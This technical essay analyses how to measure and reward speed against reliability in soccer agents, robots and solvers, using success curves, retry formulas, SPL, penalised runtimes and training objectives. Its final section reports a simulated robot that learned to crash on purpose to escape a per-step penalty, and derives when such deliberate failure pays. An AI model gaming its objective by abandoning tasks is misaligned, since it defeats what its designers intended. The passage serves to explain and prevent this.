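An average speed can't show which parts of an attempt became faster or slower. Suppose an attempt takes 100 steps, of which 80 are carrying and 20 are grasping and placing. If the robot carries the object twice as fast but takes twice as long to grasp and place it, the attempt lasts 40 + 40 = 80 steps. The robot looks 20% quicker, even though it takes more care where it is likely to fail. If it also succeeds more often, someone who saw only the averages might conclude that hurrying had made it more accurate.

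Yuan and colleagues found this sort of pattern without labelling the delicate parts by hand. They trained a second, smaller policy to choose the robot's speed, rewarding it for both speed and success. In almond pouring, the robot moved quickly while opening the container and picking up the can, slowed down to pour, and then sped up again. The attempt shown in their paper took 200 steps instead of 500. Across six tasks, the second policy made the robots more than 2.4 times as fast, though success rates on the real robot were slightly lower.

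Jing and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o choose the speed from camera images. The real robot succeeded in 96% of 50 attempts, compared with 88% at the fixed original pace, and was 1.21 times as fast. The difference of four successes could be chance, but the robot became faster with no sign of becoming less reliable. *RePace* (2026) reports a larger speedup. Its method cut the average time for cup stacking from 41.6 to 21.4 seconds, with one fewer success in 32 attempts. Speeding up the demonstrations by a constant factor cut the time to 26.8 seconds, with three fewer successes.

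Moon and colleagues' results complicate the advice to stay slow near objects. Their method sped up remote operators' movements most around grasps and releases, where FreeSpeed changes movements least. In a separate test, they retimed handheld cup-stacking demonstrations to match the pace of the fastest quarter. With the controller unchanged, the average time fell from 6.0 to 3.5 seconds, and the robot succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts both before and after.

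The two approaches are compatible because FreeSpeed leaves the policy unchanged, while Moon and colleagues retrain it. A policy trained only on hesitant grasps may need to grasp hesitantly, but training it on more fluent examples makes some of that hesitation unnecessary. A particular policy can therefore work best at a slower pace than the task requires, even in the delicate parts.

### Why a soccer agent could respond differently

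Hausknecht and Stone's agents learned to run and dribble by trial and error, without demonstrators, so any wasted steps came from their own learning. If an agent ran at the ball sideways, for example, playing the same commands faster wouldn't make it turn and face the ball.

The soccer agents also had little room to play their commands faster, because they could use only one per step and already dashed at nearly full power. Robot arms, by contrast, often copy a pace well below what their motors can manage. A researcher could strengthen the soccer agents' kicks so that the ball travelled further between touches, but this would change their dribbling as well as their speed of play.

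A researcher could easily slow a soccer agent down by capping its dash power at 70 out of 100. The agent might cope better than the robots did. Its input describes the current moment, including its own speed, so it has no sequence of past images for a new pace to distort. Many of its training episodes also went wrong, which gave it practice at recovering from mistakes, whereas the policies in the ten simulated robot tasks each learned from 50 human demonstrations. However, unlike a cup in a robot's hand, a ball keeps rolling while the player runs after it, so a slower player reaches it in a different place.

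Capping the dash power would show whether slower running affects accuracy, but not whether the agent gains anything by dribbling closer before it shoots, which is probably the delay that would matter most on an empty goal. A researcher could test that by letting the trained agent play normally until it came within a set distance of the goal, then replacing its next kick with a full-power shot. Repeating this from the same starting positions at distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres would show how many goals the last part of the approach adds. The agent would need no retraining, and it would run and dribble the same way in every condition until the shot.

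## Weighing speed and reliability together

Helios scores sooner than the best learned agent of 2015 but misses more often, so the choice between them depends on the relative importance of speed and reliability. The comparison is easier when one agent *dominates* another, meaning it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. On the empty goal, the simple hand-coded rule dominates SARSA because it scores more often (95.6% against 91.1%) and in fewer steps (48.9 against 61.3).

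Xiong and colleagues' best agent, which scored 99.7% of the time in 78.1 steps, dominates six of the seven agents from 2015. The exception is the 2015 winner, which scored 100% of the time in 108.0 steps. It is not dominated only because its scoring rate is 0.3 percentage points higher, a margin far too small to confirm with a test of 100 episodes.

Going by the published averages, four agents are on the speed–reliability frontier: the simple rule, Helios, the best agent of Xiong and colleagues, and the 2015 winner. Helios leaves the frontier if a user may combine agents. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) treats a coin toss between two algorithms as another algorithm. An agent that tossed a coin before each episode to choose between the simple rule and the best agent of Xiong and colleagues would score about 97.7% of the time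 in about 64 steps, which beats Helios on both measures.

The frontier rules out some agents but doesn't show which of the rest to choose. Graham and colleagues quote a similar puzzle from the organisers of the 2009 SAT Competition, a contest for programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. Two programs solve the same 100 problems, one in 1,000 seconds and the other in 100, but the slower program also solves one more. The organisers thought there was probably no single right answer about which program was better, and that it depended on what the user needed.

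### The share scored by each step

An agent's average time to goal can look short because the agent fails from the hard starting positions and the average leaves out failed attempts. Suppose half of all positions are easy and half are hard. Agent A always scores, taking 50 steps from the easy positions and 150 from the hard ones, so its average is 100. Agent B takes 60 steps from the easy positions and never scores from the hard ones, so its average is 60, even though it is slower than A from the easy positions.

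Averaging over all episodes can mislead too. *RoboAware* (2026), a study of robot skills, reports times for all trials and for successful trials, and warns that the all-trial times can look short because failed trials may end early. Similarly, an attacker that kicks the ball out of play at step 20 has a short episode. Hu and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing times only on starting positions from which both versions of a policy succeed, but this leaves out the positions where reliability differs.

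A curve avoids these problems without discarding any episodes. For each step t, it gives the share of all episodes in which the agent has scored by then:

F(t) = (episodes with a goal at or before step t) / (all episodes)

Failed episodes stay in the denominator, so the curve levels off at the goal percentage. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) uses the same kind of curve to compare optimisation algorithms, which search for the lowest value of a function. The curves show what share of the problems each algorithm solves within a given time, and how long each takes to solve a given share.

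For any deadline in soccer, the best agent is the one whose curve is highest at that step. If the attacker has 100 steps, for example, the curves should be compared at step 100. The published results give only average scoring times, so the table below assumes that each agent's times are spread evenly between half its average and one and a half times its average. This spread is invented, but the averages and goal percentages are measured.

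| Agent | By step 50 | By step 75 | By step 100 | By step 150 | By step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hand-coded rule | 50% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Helios | 19% | 52% | 86% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Best agent of Xiong and colleagues | 14% | 46% | 78% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Best 2015 agent | 0% | 19% | 43% | 89% | 100% |

With this spread, the 2015 agent overtakes Helios at about step 158. Helios is the better choice for any shorter deadline.

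The real curves must cross as well. The area above an agent's curve, up to step 500, equals its average episode length if every failure counts as 500 steps. This average is 108 steps for the 2015 agent and about 88 for Helios. Because the area above the 2015 agent's curve is larger, that curve must be below Helios's at some point, even though it finishes higher.

If one agent's curve is never below another's, that agent is at least as good for every deadline and under any scoring rule that never values a later goal more than an earlier one. Choosing a different rule of this kind therefore cannot reverse the ranking. This condition is stricter than being better on two averages.

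When the curves cross and the deadline is uncertain, a user can average the height of each curve over the likely deadlines. The discount factor does this implicitly, giving short deadlines more weight than long ones. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere up to step 500, the chance of scoring in time is

p × (1 − T/500)

where p is the goal percentage, written as a fraction, and T is the time to goal. This needs no assumption about how the times are spread. It gives 0.86 for the simple rule, 0.84 for the best agent of Xiong and colleagues, 0.82 for Helios and 0.78 for the 2015 agent.

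### Repeated attempts

A robot that picks items in a warehouse makes one attempt after another, so its owner cares about successes per hour. The soccer equivalent is goals per step:

p / (p × T_success + (1 − p) × T_failure)

T_success is the time to goal, and T_failure is the average length of a failed attempt. If failures last as long as successes, the formula reduces to p / T_success. At the other extreme in this task, every failure lasts until the 500-step limit.

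| Agent | Goals per 100 steps, failures as long as successes | Goals per 100 steps, failures of 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hand-coded rule | 1.96 | 1.39 |
| SARSA | 1.49 | 0.91 |
| Helios | 1.34 | 1.09 |
| Best agent of Xiong and colleagues | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| Best 2015 agent | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The 2015 agent never misses, but it takes so long on each goal that it does poorly in both columns. When failures are long, SARSA falls from second place to last, and Xiong and colleagues' best agent overtakes Helios. A benchmark that reports goals per hour should therefore also report how long failures last.

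A slower agent can still score more goals per step. In tests by Hausknecht and colleagues, SARSA took longer to score against a lone goalkeeper than both Helios and the simple rule. But assuming failed attempts last as long as successful ones, it scored 1.04 goals per 100 steps, compared with 0.94 for the simple rule and 0.93 for Helios.

Sometimes a user needs only one goal and can keep trying until it comes. An agent that scores with probability p fails (1 − p)/p times, on average, before its first success. The expected time to a first goal is therefore

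T_success + ((1 − p)/p) × T_failure

This is the number of steps per goal, or 1 divided by the number of goals per step. The two uses therefore rank agents in the same order, as long as a failure takes the same amount of time in both.

For Helios, (1 − p)/p is about 0.0395, or one failure for every 25 goals. Its expected time is 72 + 0.0395 × T_failure, while the 2015 agent, which never failed in its test, needs 108 steps. Helios is slower only if

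T_failure > 36/0.0395 ≈ 911 steps

An episode can't last longer than 500 steps, so Helios is the better choice if only time inside the simulator counts. But a failure can also take up time afterwards, for example if someone has to fetch the ball and put the player back. The break-even of 911 steps is about 91 seconds of simulated time, and dealing with a spilled drink or a jammed machine could easily take a robot's owner longer than that.

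Helios never has the shortest expected time when all the agents are compared this way. The simple rule is fastest if a failure adds less than about 680 steps, the best agent of Xiong and colleagues is fastest between about 680 and 9,900 steps, and the 2015 agent is fastest above that. The 9,900 figure depends entirely on the difference between goal percentages of 99.7% and 100%, so sampling error makes it almost meaningless. The 2015 agent's break-even with Helios, 911 steps, is uncertain for the same reason. It rises to about 1,900 steps if the 2015 agent's true goal percentage is 98%.

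The retry formula also assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. Suppose an agent always scores from half of the starting positions and scores half the time from the others. Its goal percentage is 75%, so the formula predicts one failure for every three goals. If the agent has to retry from the same position after each miss, it will average one failure for every two goals. If it can never score from some positions, it will never finish when it starts from one of them. The difference matters little for Helios if noise causes its misses, as Hausknecht and Stone believed, because a second attempt from the same position would then usually succeed.

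### A single attempt

If an agent gets one attempt, with no deadline and no penalty for taking longer, only the goal percentage matters. By that measure, the 2015 agent beats Helios, but its lead over the best agent of Xiong and colleagues is too small to rely on.

If time matters, the user has to decide how many extra steps an additional goal is worth. Over 100 attempts, the 2015 agent scores 3.8 more goals than Helios but takes about 3,600 more steps, assuming that Helios's failures last as long as its successes. That is about 950 extra steps for each additional goal.

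By the same calculation, moving along the frontier from the simple rule to the best agent of Xiong and colleagues adds about 710 steps for each additional goal. Moving from there to the 2015 agent adds about 10,000. A user who would accept at most 2,000 extra steps for each additional goal would therefore choose the best agent of Xiong and colleagues.

### Success weighted by path length

Researchers in robot navigation also have to compare robots that differ in both success and efficiency. A working group of these researchers, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended a single main measure called *success weighted by path length*, or SPL:

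SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(dᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of attempts. Sᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the destination, and dᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. An attempt scores 1 if the robot arrives by the shortest path, less if it takes a detour, and 0 if it fails.

Anderson and colleagues give an example that also shows SPL's main weakness. A robot that takes the shortest path but fails half the time has an SPL of 0.5, the same as one that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary. Someone who needs a package delivered would rarely consider the two equally good.

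*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) criticises SPL for measuring distance rather than time. Pausing or turning on the spot doesn't lower a robot's score, because neither lengthens its path. The shortest path may also be slow, since tight turns around obstacles can force a robot to slow down. The proposed alternative weights success by completion time.

A time-based version of the score would rank the soccer agents in roughly the same order as goals per 100 steps would if failed attempts lasted as long as successful ones. Halving the time to goal would raise the score as much as doubling the goal percentage. The length of a failed attempt wouldn't affect the score, since a failure counts as zero whether it ends after 10 steps or 500.

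*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) adds that SPL scores from sets of tasks with very different path lengths aren't comparable. Five wasted metres halve the score on a five-metre path but lower it by only 9% on a fifty-metre one. SPL is still used despite these criticisms, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls it a key metric. Anderson and colleagues suggested reporting other measures alongside it, including the full distribution of path efficiency, the number of collisions, and the time and energy used.

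### Expected running time and penalised averages

Optimisation researchers use the retry formula, usually under the name *expected running time*. Hansen and colleagues estimate it by dividing the total steps across all runs, successful or not, by the number of successes. Each step is one evaluation of the function to be minimised. This lets them compare algorithms with very different success rates in units that a user can understand.

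The estimate depends on when failed runs stop. Helios's expected time to a goal is about 75 steps if its failures last 72 steps and about 92 if they last 500. An agent could therefore improve its score by giving up early on unpromising attempts. Hansen and colleagues consider this a fault if stopping is just an implementation detail, but an advantage if knowing when to stop matters in practice. They also warn that the estimate is unreliable when successes are rare, since even 4 successes in 15 runs are not significantly better than none.

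With no successes, the expected running time is infinite. *Greedy Restart Schedules* (2025) says that researchers who compare methods for choosing algorithms usually replace this infinite value with a large penalty. Another variant, which *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) calls SP1, assumes that failed runs last as long as successful ones. The figure of 1.34 goals per 100 steps for Helios is based on the same assumption.

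Testers of logic solvers usually stop a program after a fixed cutoff time. The *penalised average runtime* is the average over all runs, with each unfinished run counted as c times the cutoff. *ParamILS* (2014), which describes a program for tuning solvers, gives a practical reason to care about unfinished runs. Tuning for the median time had produced solvers that timed out on a large minority of problems, because a median hardly reflects the slowest runs.

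The table below gives this measure for the soccer agents (lower is better), with a cutoff of 500 steps and every miss counted as an unfinished run.

| Penalty | Simple hand-coded rule | Best agent of Xiong and colleagues | Helios | Best 2015 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 69 | 79 | 88 | 108 |
| c = 2 | 91 | 81 | 107 | 108 |
| c = 10 | 267 | 93 | 259 | 108 |

The 2015 agent is clearly worse than Helios at c = 1, level with it at c = 2 and far better at c = 10. According to Graham and colleagues, the 2021 SAT Competition used c = 2. Other researchers use 10, which is the basis of the PAR10 score in *Run2Survive* (2020). Either choice is reasonable if it matches how bad a failure is in practice, but Graham and colleagues object that people usually choose c arbitrarily.

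A penalised average can fall when the cutoff rises. Suppose a solver finishes nine problems in 10 seconds each and needs 110 seconds for the tenth. With a cutoff of 100 seconds and c = 10, the unfinished run counts as 1,000 seconds, so the average is 109 seconds. With a cutoff of 120 seconds, the tenth run finishes and the average drops to 20 seconds, although the solver is no faster.

Without the cutoff, though, the average may depend on runs that nobody would wait for. In an example from Graham and colleagues, one algorithm solves 99 of 100 problems in a second each but hasn't solved the last after ten days. Another spends ten days on each problem and solves none. Most people would prefer the first, but its average would be worse if it needed a century for its last problem and the second needed only slightly more than ten days for each.

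Graham and colleagues base their alternative on the user's preferences. The user compares a guaranteed result at time t with a gamble that gives either an immediate result or no result before the cutoff. The value of a result at time t is the probability of an immediate result at which the user finds the two options equally attractive. Graham and colleagues prove that anyone whose preferences meet six conditions, such as consistency and never preferring a later result, must rank algorithms by the average of this value.

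Suppose every goal comes at the agent's average time, and a user values a goal at step 72 at 0.95 and one at step 108 at 0.90. Helios is then worth 0.962 × 0.95, or about 0.91, which is more than the 2015 agent's 0.90. If the user values the later goal at 0.93 instead, the 2015 agent is worth more. The user still has to judge how much a later goal is worth in the task, but doesn't have to choose a penalty.

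### Combined scores in psychology

In psychology experiments, some people answer quickly and make many mistakes, while others answer slowly and make few. *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures* (Vandierendonck, 2021) compares several scores that combine speed and accuracy. In the formulas below, RT is the average response time, PC the proportion of correct answers and PE the proportion of errors.

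| Score | Formula | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse efficiency score | RT / PC | Lower |
| Rate correct score | PC / RT | Higher |
| Linear integrated speed–accuracy score (LISAS) | RT + PE × (spread of RT / spread of PE) | Lower |
| Balanced integration score (BIS) | standardised PC − standardised RT | Higher |

The spread is the standard deviation, and a standardised value is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. LISAS and BIS use the standard deviation to put times and errors on a common scale before adding them.

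The inverse efficiency score equals the retry formula when failures take as long as successes. It is 75 for Helios and 108 for the 2015 agent. Psychologists, however, often want to compare people's ability regardless of how cautious each person chose to be. For that purpose, a score should stay the same when someone trades speed for accuracy along the same frontier. Vandierendonck notes that Townsend and Ashby, who introduced inverse efficiency, warned against using it when such a trade-off was likely.

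In *Same same but different*, Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022) tested LISAS and BIS on simulated people. In their model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then answers. Raising the threshold makes the person slower and more accurate without changing their ability. They simulated 1,000 experiments with 20 people each, changing only the threshold. The average response time rose from 487 to 510 milliseconds, and accuracy from 87% to 89%.

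LISAS showed a significant difference in 85% of the experiments, even though ability had not changed. BIS showed one in 6.7%, close to the 5% expected by chance. Inverse efficiency would also have favoured the hastier setting, with a score of about 560 milliseconds against 573 for the other.

LISAS and BIS differ because LISAS calculates the spread from the variation between single answers, while BIS uses the variation between people's averages. In the simulation, LISAS gave accuracy too little weight, so the gain of two percentage points offset only about 7 of the additional 23 milliseconds.

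Vandierendonck had found that every score he tested, including BIS, responded to realistic changes in caution. Liesefeld and Janczyk attribute his result to mistakes in his simulations and analysis. Their own results support BIS, though not as a perfect correction. In some simulations with larger changes in caution, it responded in 10% to 11% of experiments.

BIS is also a poor way to choose between two agents, because the result can depend on a third. Among the four agents on the soccer frontier, the 2015 agent has a BIS of −0.42 and Helios −0.62, so the 2015 agent looks better. Adding SARSA to the group changes the averages and spreads, which moves the 2015 agent to −0.66 and Helios to −0.02, putting Helios well ahead even though neither agent has changed.

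A score that ignores caution is also of little use to someone choosing an agent, because they are choosing a position on the speed-reliability frontier. Such a score would be more useful for comparing two training methods, but a researcher could instead run each method's agents at several speeds and compare the resulting frontiers.

### How robot benchmarks report time

*Is Success All You Need?* (2026) finds that most widely used benchmarks for robot policies emphasise the overall success rate. BEHAVIOR's 2025 *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks policies by the share of a task's sub-goals they complete, which gives credit for partial success but not for speed.

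Other benchmarks add time as a separate measure. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports a "time to success" that covers only successful trials, so this measure has the same weakness as time to goal. *PACE-Bench* (2026) describes RoboEval, a benchmark that measures efficiency, coordination and stability as well as task progress.

Agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in speed. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inference Efficiency to Embodied Efficiency*, tested two trimmed versions of one robot policy 50 times each on a simulated task, putting cream cheese in a basket. Both versions succeeded every time, but the one with 5% of its network's weights removed took 13 seconds, while the one with 20% removed took 21 seconds despite needing less computation.

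Li and colleagues also measured how smoothly the robots moved. On one set of tasks, two policies had identical success rates, but one was 1.5% faster and moved 34.5% more jerkily. The faster policy would rank higher on a frontier that included only speed and success rate, even though its movements might wear out the robot sooner.

*π∗0.6* (2025) reports success rate and *throughput*, the number of successful tasks per hour, for robots that fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. Its training method more than doubled throughput on the espresso task and on a varied laundry task. Throughput can rise because a robot became faster or more reliable, so the success rate is needed to tell which. An attempt counts as a success only if the robot finishes within a time limit of 200 to 600 seconds, depending on the task, which makes the success rate one point on the curve showing the share of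 attempts that have succeeded by each moment.

PhAIL, a leaderboard for robot arms that move items between containers, reports units per hour and the average time between failures or requests for human help, which are closer to what a warehouse pays for. Suppose one robot picks 60 items per hour while running and needs help every 10 minutes, and another picks 50 and needs help every hour. If each interruption lasts 3 minutes, the faster robot averages about 46 items per hour and the slower one about 48. The slower robot also needs a person about once an hour, while the faster one needs a person four or five times.

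### Choosing a measure

| Use | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with no deadline | Success rate | Ignores time |
| One attempt with a known deadline | Share of all attempts that succeed by the deadline | A different deadline can change the ranking |
| One attempt with an uncertain deadline | Average height of the success curve over the likely deadlines | Requires an estimate of those deadlines |
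| One attempt when time has a cost | Value of a success minus the cost of the time | The user has to set a price |
| Many attempts in a row | Successes per hour, including failed attempts and resets | Ignores damage unless the user converts it into time |
| One success with retries | T_success + ((1 − p)/p) × T_failure | Assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success |
| Tests with a cutoff and a known cost of failure | Penalised average runtime | An arbitrary penalty can decide the winner |
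| Navigation to a destination | Success weighted by path length, with success rate and time beside it | Treats a path twice as long as equal to failing half the time |
| Comparing ability between people or agents that differ in caution | Frontiers measured at several speeds, or BIS if that is impractical | BIS depends on who else is in the group |

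## Training an agent to care about time

A designer who has decided how many extra steps a goal is worth still has to write that decision into the training objective. Hausknecht and Stone's agents were probably slow mostly because they hadn't learned to play faster, so more time pressure might not have helped them much. But an agent that learns well will tend towards whatever pace its objective favours, and the usual ways of encouraging speed favour different paces.

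### A penalty for every step

With a goal worth 1 and a step penalty of c, the value of a policy is

V = p − c × (average episode length)

Each step has the same penalty, c, whether it is the tenth or the four-hundredth. Raising the goal percentage by one point makes up for 0.01/c extra steps, which is 10 steps at c = 0.001.

If Helios's failures last as long as its successes, its value is 0.962 − 72c. The best learned agent of 2015 has a value of 1 − 108c. Helios comes out ahead when

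36c > 0.038, so c > 0.00106

The 2015 agent takes 950 extra steps for each additional goal, so this break-even penalty is 1/950 per step. A designer who would accept at most 500 extra steps for a goal would set the penalty at 1/500, or 0.002.

The result depends on how long failures last. If every failure ran to the 500-step limit, Helios's average episode would take 88 steps and the break-even penalty would rise to 0.0019. If failures last as long as successes, the 2015 agent is best only when the penalty is below about 0.0001. Xiong and colleagues' best agent wins from there up to 0.0014, and the simple hand-coded rule wins above that.

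The penalty also has to fit the scale of the other rewards. A goal earned 5 in the 2015 formula. If a miss lost only that reward and there were no discount, the break-even penalty would be about 0.0053.

A step penalty suits tasks in which every minute of delay is equally bad, such as those that use a machine with a constant running cost. It works best with the discount factor γ at or very near 1. With γ = 0.99, discounted penalties of c per step cannot total more than c/(1 − γ), or 100c, so a long delay is penalized hardly more than a moderate one.

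### A lower discount factor

Under a discounted reward given only for goals, each step of delay reduces the agent's expected return by a fraction 1 − γ. An attacker that is sure to score therefore loses twice as much by waiting as one with a 50% chance, whereas a step penalty would subtract the same amount from both.

To choose γ, the designer can decide what share s of the success probability is worth giving up to save k steps, and set

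γ = (1 − s)^(1/k)

Giving up 1% to save 10 steps, for example, means a γ of about 0.999.

Discounts and step penalties can amount to the same objective. Suppose the agent pays 1 at every step until it scores and receives no other reward. The discounted total after T steps is

1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

An agent penalised by 1 at each step until it scores at time T has a total discounted penalty of (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). If it never scores and the penalties never stop, γ^T is 0 and the total is 1/(1 − γ). Minimising the average total penalty therefore ranks policies exactly as maximising the average of γ^T does. This equivalence fails if an episode can end without a goal, because the penalties then stop.

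A discount suits tasks that may be interrupted at any moment. It is also the easiest option to try, because most training algorithms already have one. But a low γ can make the reward for a distant goal too small to learn from. At γ = 0.9, a goal 100 steps away is worth less than 0.00003 of its full value.

### A deadline the agent can see

With a deadline of L steps, the agent maximises its probability of scoring in time:

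V = P(T ≤ L)

An extra step makes no difference while the agent is sure to finish in time, but near the time limit it can make the agent miss the goal. *Probabilistic Planning with Risk-Sensitive Criterion* credits Yu, Lin and Yan (1998) with the general version of this problem, in which a planner maximises the probability that total cost stays within a limit.

Showing the agent how much time is left can make a large difference to how often it scores. Suppose an attacker can shoot at once and score 80% of the time, or spend 30 more steps approaching the goal and score 97% of the time. It gets the ball with 50 steps left in half of its episodes and with 20 left in the other half. If it can see the clock, it approaches only when there is time, and scores in about 89% of episodes. Without a clock, it must do the same thing in both cases. It scores in 80% of episodes if it always shoots at once,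 and in 49% if it always approaches first.

The soccer agents received 58 numbers as input, and adding the remaining time would be a small change. A designer could also pick a random deadline for each training episode and show it to the agent. A single policy could then learn both hurried and careful play, and the user could choose the pace after training, much as Jing and colleagues' robot accepts a requested speed.

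A deadline suits tasks where a late success is useless, such as picking a bag off a moving belt. A tight deadline makes learning harder, because an untrained agent that never scores in time receives no reward. Starting with a loose deadline and tightening it during training should help.

### Success first and time second

Some designers may not want to trade any reliability for speed. They can compare goal percentages first and use time only to break ties, so policy A beats policy B if p_A > p_B, or if p_A = p_B and A is faster.

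Under this rule, any gain in reliability, however small, justifies any number of extra steps. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, illustrate the problem with a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. The person can swim, with some risk of drifting over the edge, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge and cross safely. The risk shrinks the farther the person walks before swimming, until hardly any is left, but the success-first rule still requires walking all the way to the bridge.

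Learned agents' measured success rates almost never tie, which adds a practical difficulty. Under the rule, the 2015 agent would rank above Xiong and colleagues' best because of a 0.3-point lead that could easily be chance, even though the 2015 agent takes 30 more steps per goal.

A tolerance makes the rule usable. Among the frontier agents, Xiong and colleagues' agent is the fastest within 1 percentage point of the best, and the simple hand-coded rule is the fastest within 5 points. During training, a designer could set a target success rate, raise the step penalty while the agent is above the target and lower it when the agent falls below. This suits tasks where choosing an acceptable failure rate is easier than deciding how heavily to penalize a failure.

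### Planning when some failures are final

Researchers in automated planning, where a program computes a policy from a known model of the task, have worked out what these choices imply. Their standard problem is the *stochastic shortest path*, in which an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost when actions have uncertain results. It includes no reward for success because it assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state.

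A *dead end* is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, such as the bottom of a staircase for a robot on wheels. In the mathematical model, an agent in a dead end goes on paying forever. If 1% of a policy's attempts end there and the rest take 72 steps, its expected cost is

0.99 × 72 + 0.01 × ∞ = ∞

When every policy carries some risk of a dead end, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so minimising expected cost can't distinguish a good policy from one that fails 99% of the time.

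Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, separate three cases. If the agent can avoid dead ends entirely from its starting position, the ordinary objective still works, because any policy that risks one has an infinite cost and is ruled out. If it can't avoid them, the designer can either set a finite penalty D for failing or treat failure as infinitely bad.

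The obvious way to apply a finite penalty is to charge D when the agent enters a dead end, but this can give absurd results. Suppose the only action in some state costs ε(D + 1) and leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

A state with some chance of success now looks worse than a hopeless one, and raising the penalty D doesn't help. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state for a penalty of D, which caps every state's cost at D. The task is then an ordinary shortest-path problem again, because the agent can always finish by giving up.

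If we again assume that failed attempts last as long as successful ones, the finite-penalty cost for the soccer agents is roughly T + D(1 − p). Dividing this cost by D gives a penalty of 1/D for each step and a reward of 1 for a goal, so penalizing failure and penalizing each step express the same trade-off.

A finite penalty for failure can give policies of very different reliability the same expected cost. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 and reaches it half the time. If the penalty for not reaching the goal, D, is 4, the second action's expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4, which is also 3. With a slightly lower D, the second action would have the lower expected cost despite being less reliable.

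When failure is infinitely bad, they use the success-first rule and average cost only over attempts that reach the goal. They prove that any finite penalty D above some threshold selects the same policies. Among the four frontier soccer agents, the threshold is about 10,000 steps. No general way to find it in advance is known, but D = 500 was always enough in their tests on two sets of planning problems. Solving the finite-penalty version was at least ten times as fast as solving the infinite-penalty one. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, later reported a speed-up of up to ten times over the best earlier methods.

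A value of D that works for one task may be far too low for another, and Freire and Delgado prove that the same is true of γ. Their alternative, called GUBS, gives each attempt the utility

U = u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and u(C) if it doesn't

Here C is the total cost, and u falls as C rises but stays between a fixed minimum and maximum. If K is larger than the difference between that minimum and maximum, even the slowest success is better than any failure.

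That condition concerns single attempts. For whole policies, which mix successes and failures, Freire and Delgado prove a limit on how much reliability the criterion can trade away. A policy with success probability p′ can beat one with a higher probability p only if

p′/p > K/(K + gap)

If K equals the gap, a faster policy could still win with just over half the success rate of a slower one. With a gap of 1 and K above about 25, Helios could not beat an agent that always scores, whatever their times.

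A much smaller K can be enough when the times are known. Suppose u(C) = e^(−0.01C), each agent scores every goal at its average time, and failed attempts keep accruing cost until u reaches 0. Helios is worth 0.962 × (0.487 + K) and the 2015 agent is worth 0.340 + K, so the 2015 agent is better when K is above about 3.4.

Crispino, Freire and Delgado (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, explain why such a limit is useful. In their example, a person has twelve hours to reach an airport. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, leaving in two hours succeeds with probability 0.998, and staying at home never succeeds. Under the success-first rule, leaving now is always best. GUBS can allow the later departure while ruling out staying at home. With discounts or finite penalties, a badly chosen setting could make staying at home the best policy.

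GUBS is harder to use because the best action can depend on how much cost the agent has already accumulated. The agent has to keep track of that cost, as an agent with a deadline has to keep track of time.

### Failing on purpose

Learning agents sometimes learn to abandon a task rather than complete it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning with Training Wheels*, trained a simulated robot to drive to a target without hitting obstacles. It received a large reward for arriving, a large penalty for crashing and, in one experiment, a constant penalty for each step that did neither. With DDPG, the algorithm behind the 2015 soccer agents, the robot at first often ran out of time. After about 80,000 training steps, it had learned to crash, which stopped the per-step penalty.

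To see when this pays, let c be the step penalty and n the number of steps still to come if the agent carries on. Let q be its chance of success, G the reward for success and F the cost of failing at once. Suppose an agent that carries on either succeeds or runs out of time, and running out of time costs nothing beyond the step penalties. Carrying on is then worth qG − cn, and ending the attempt is worth −F. Deliberate failure pays when

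cn > F + qG

In words, the penalties still to come have to exceed the cost of failure plus the expected value of success.

A beginner is most at risk of learning to give up, because its chance of scoring, q, is close to zero. If a goal is worth 1, a miss carries no penalty, and a soccer agent has 500 steps left and a 1% chance of scoring, it does better by kicking the ball out of play once the penalty per step, c, exceeds 0.00002. A trained agent that always scores in 108 steps would give up only if c exceeded 0.0093. The penalty at which Helios overtakes the 2015 agent, 0.00106, is therefore safe for a trained agent but about fifty times too high for this beginner.

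Xie and colleagues' second algorithm supports this explanation. It used the same reward but could hand control to a simple program that steered straight for the target. The robot again went from running out of time to crashing, this time within 3,000 steps, and then learned to reach the target. A better policy than crashing was evidently possible under that reward, but plain DDPG had not found it because its robot so rarely reached the target.

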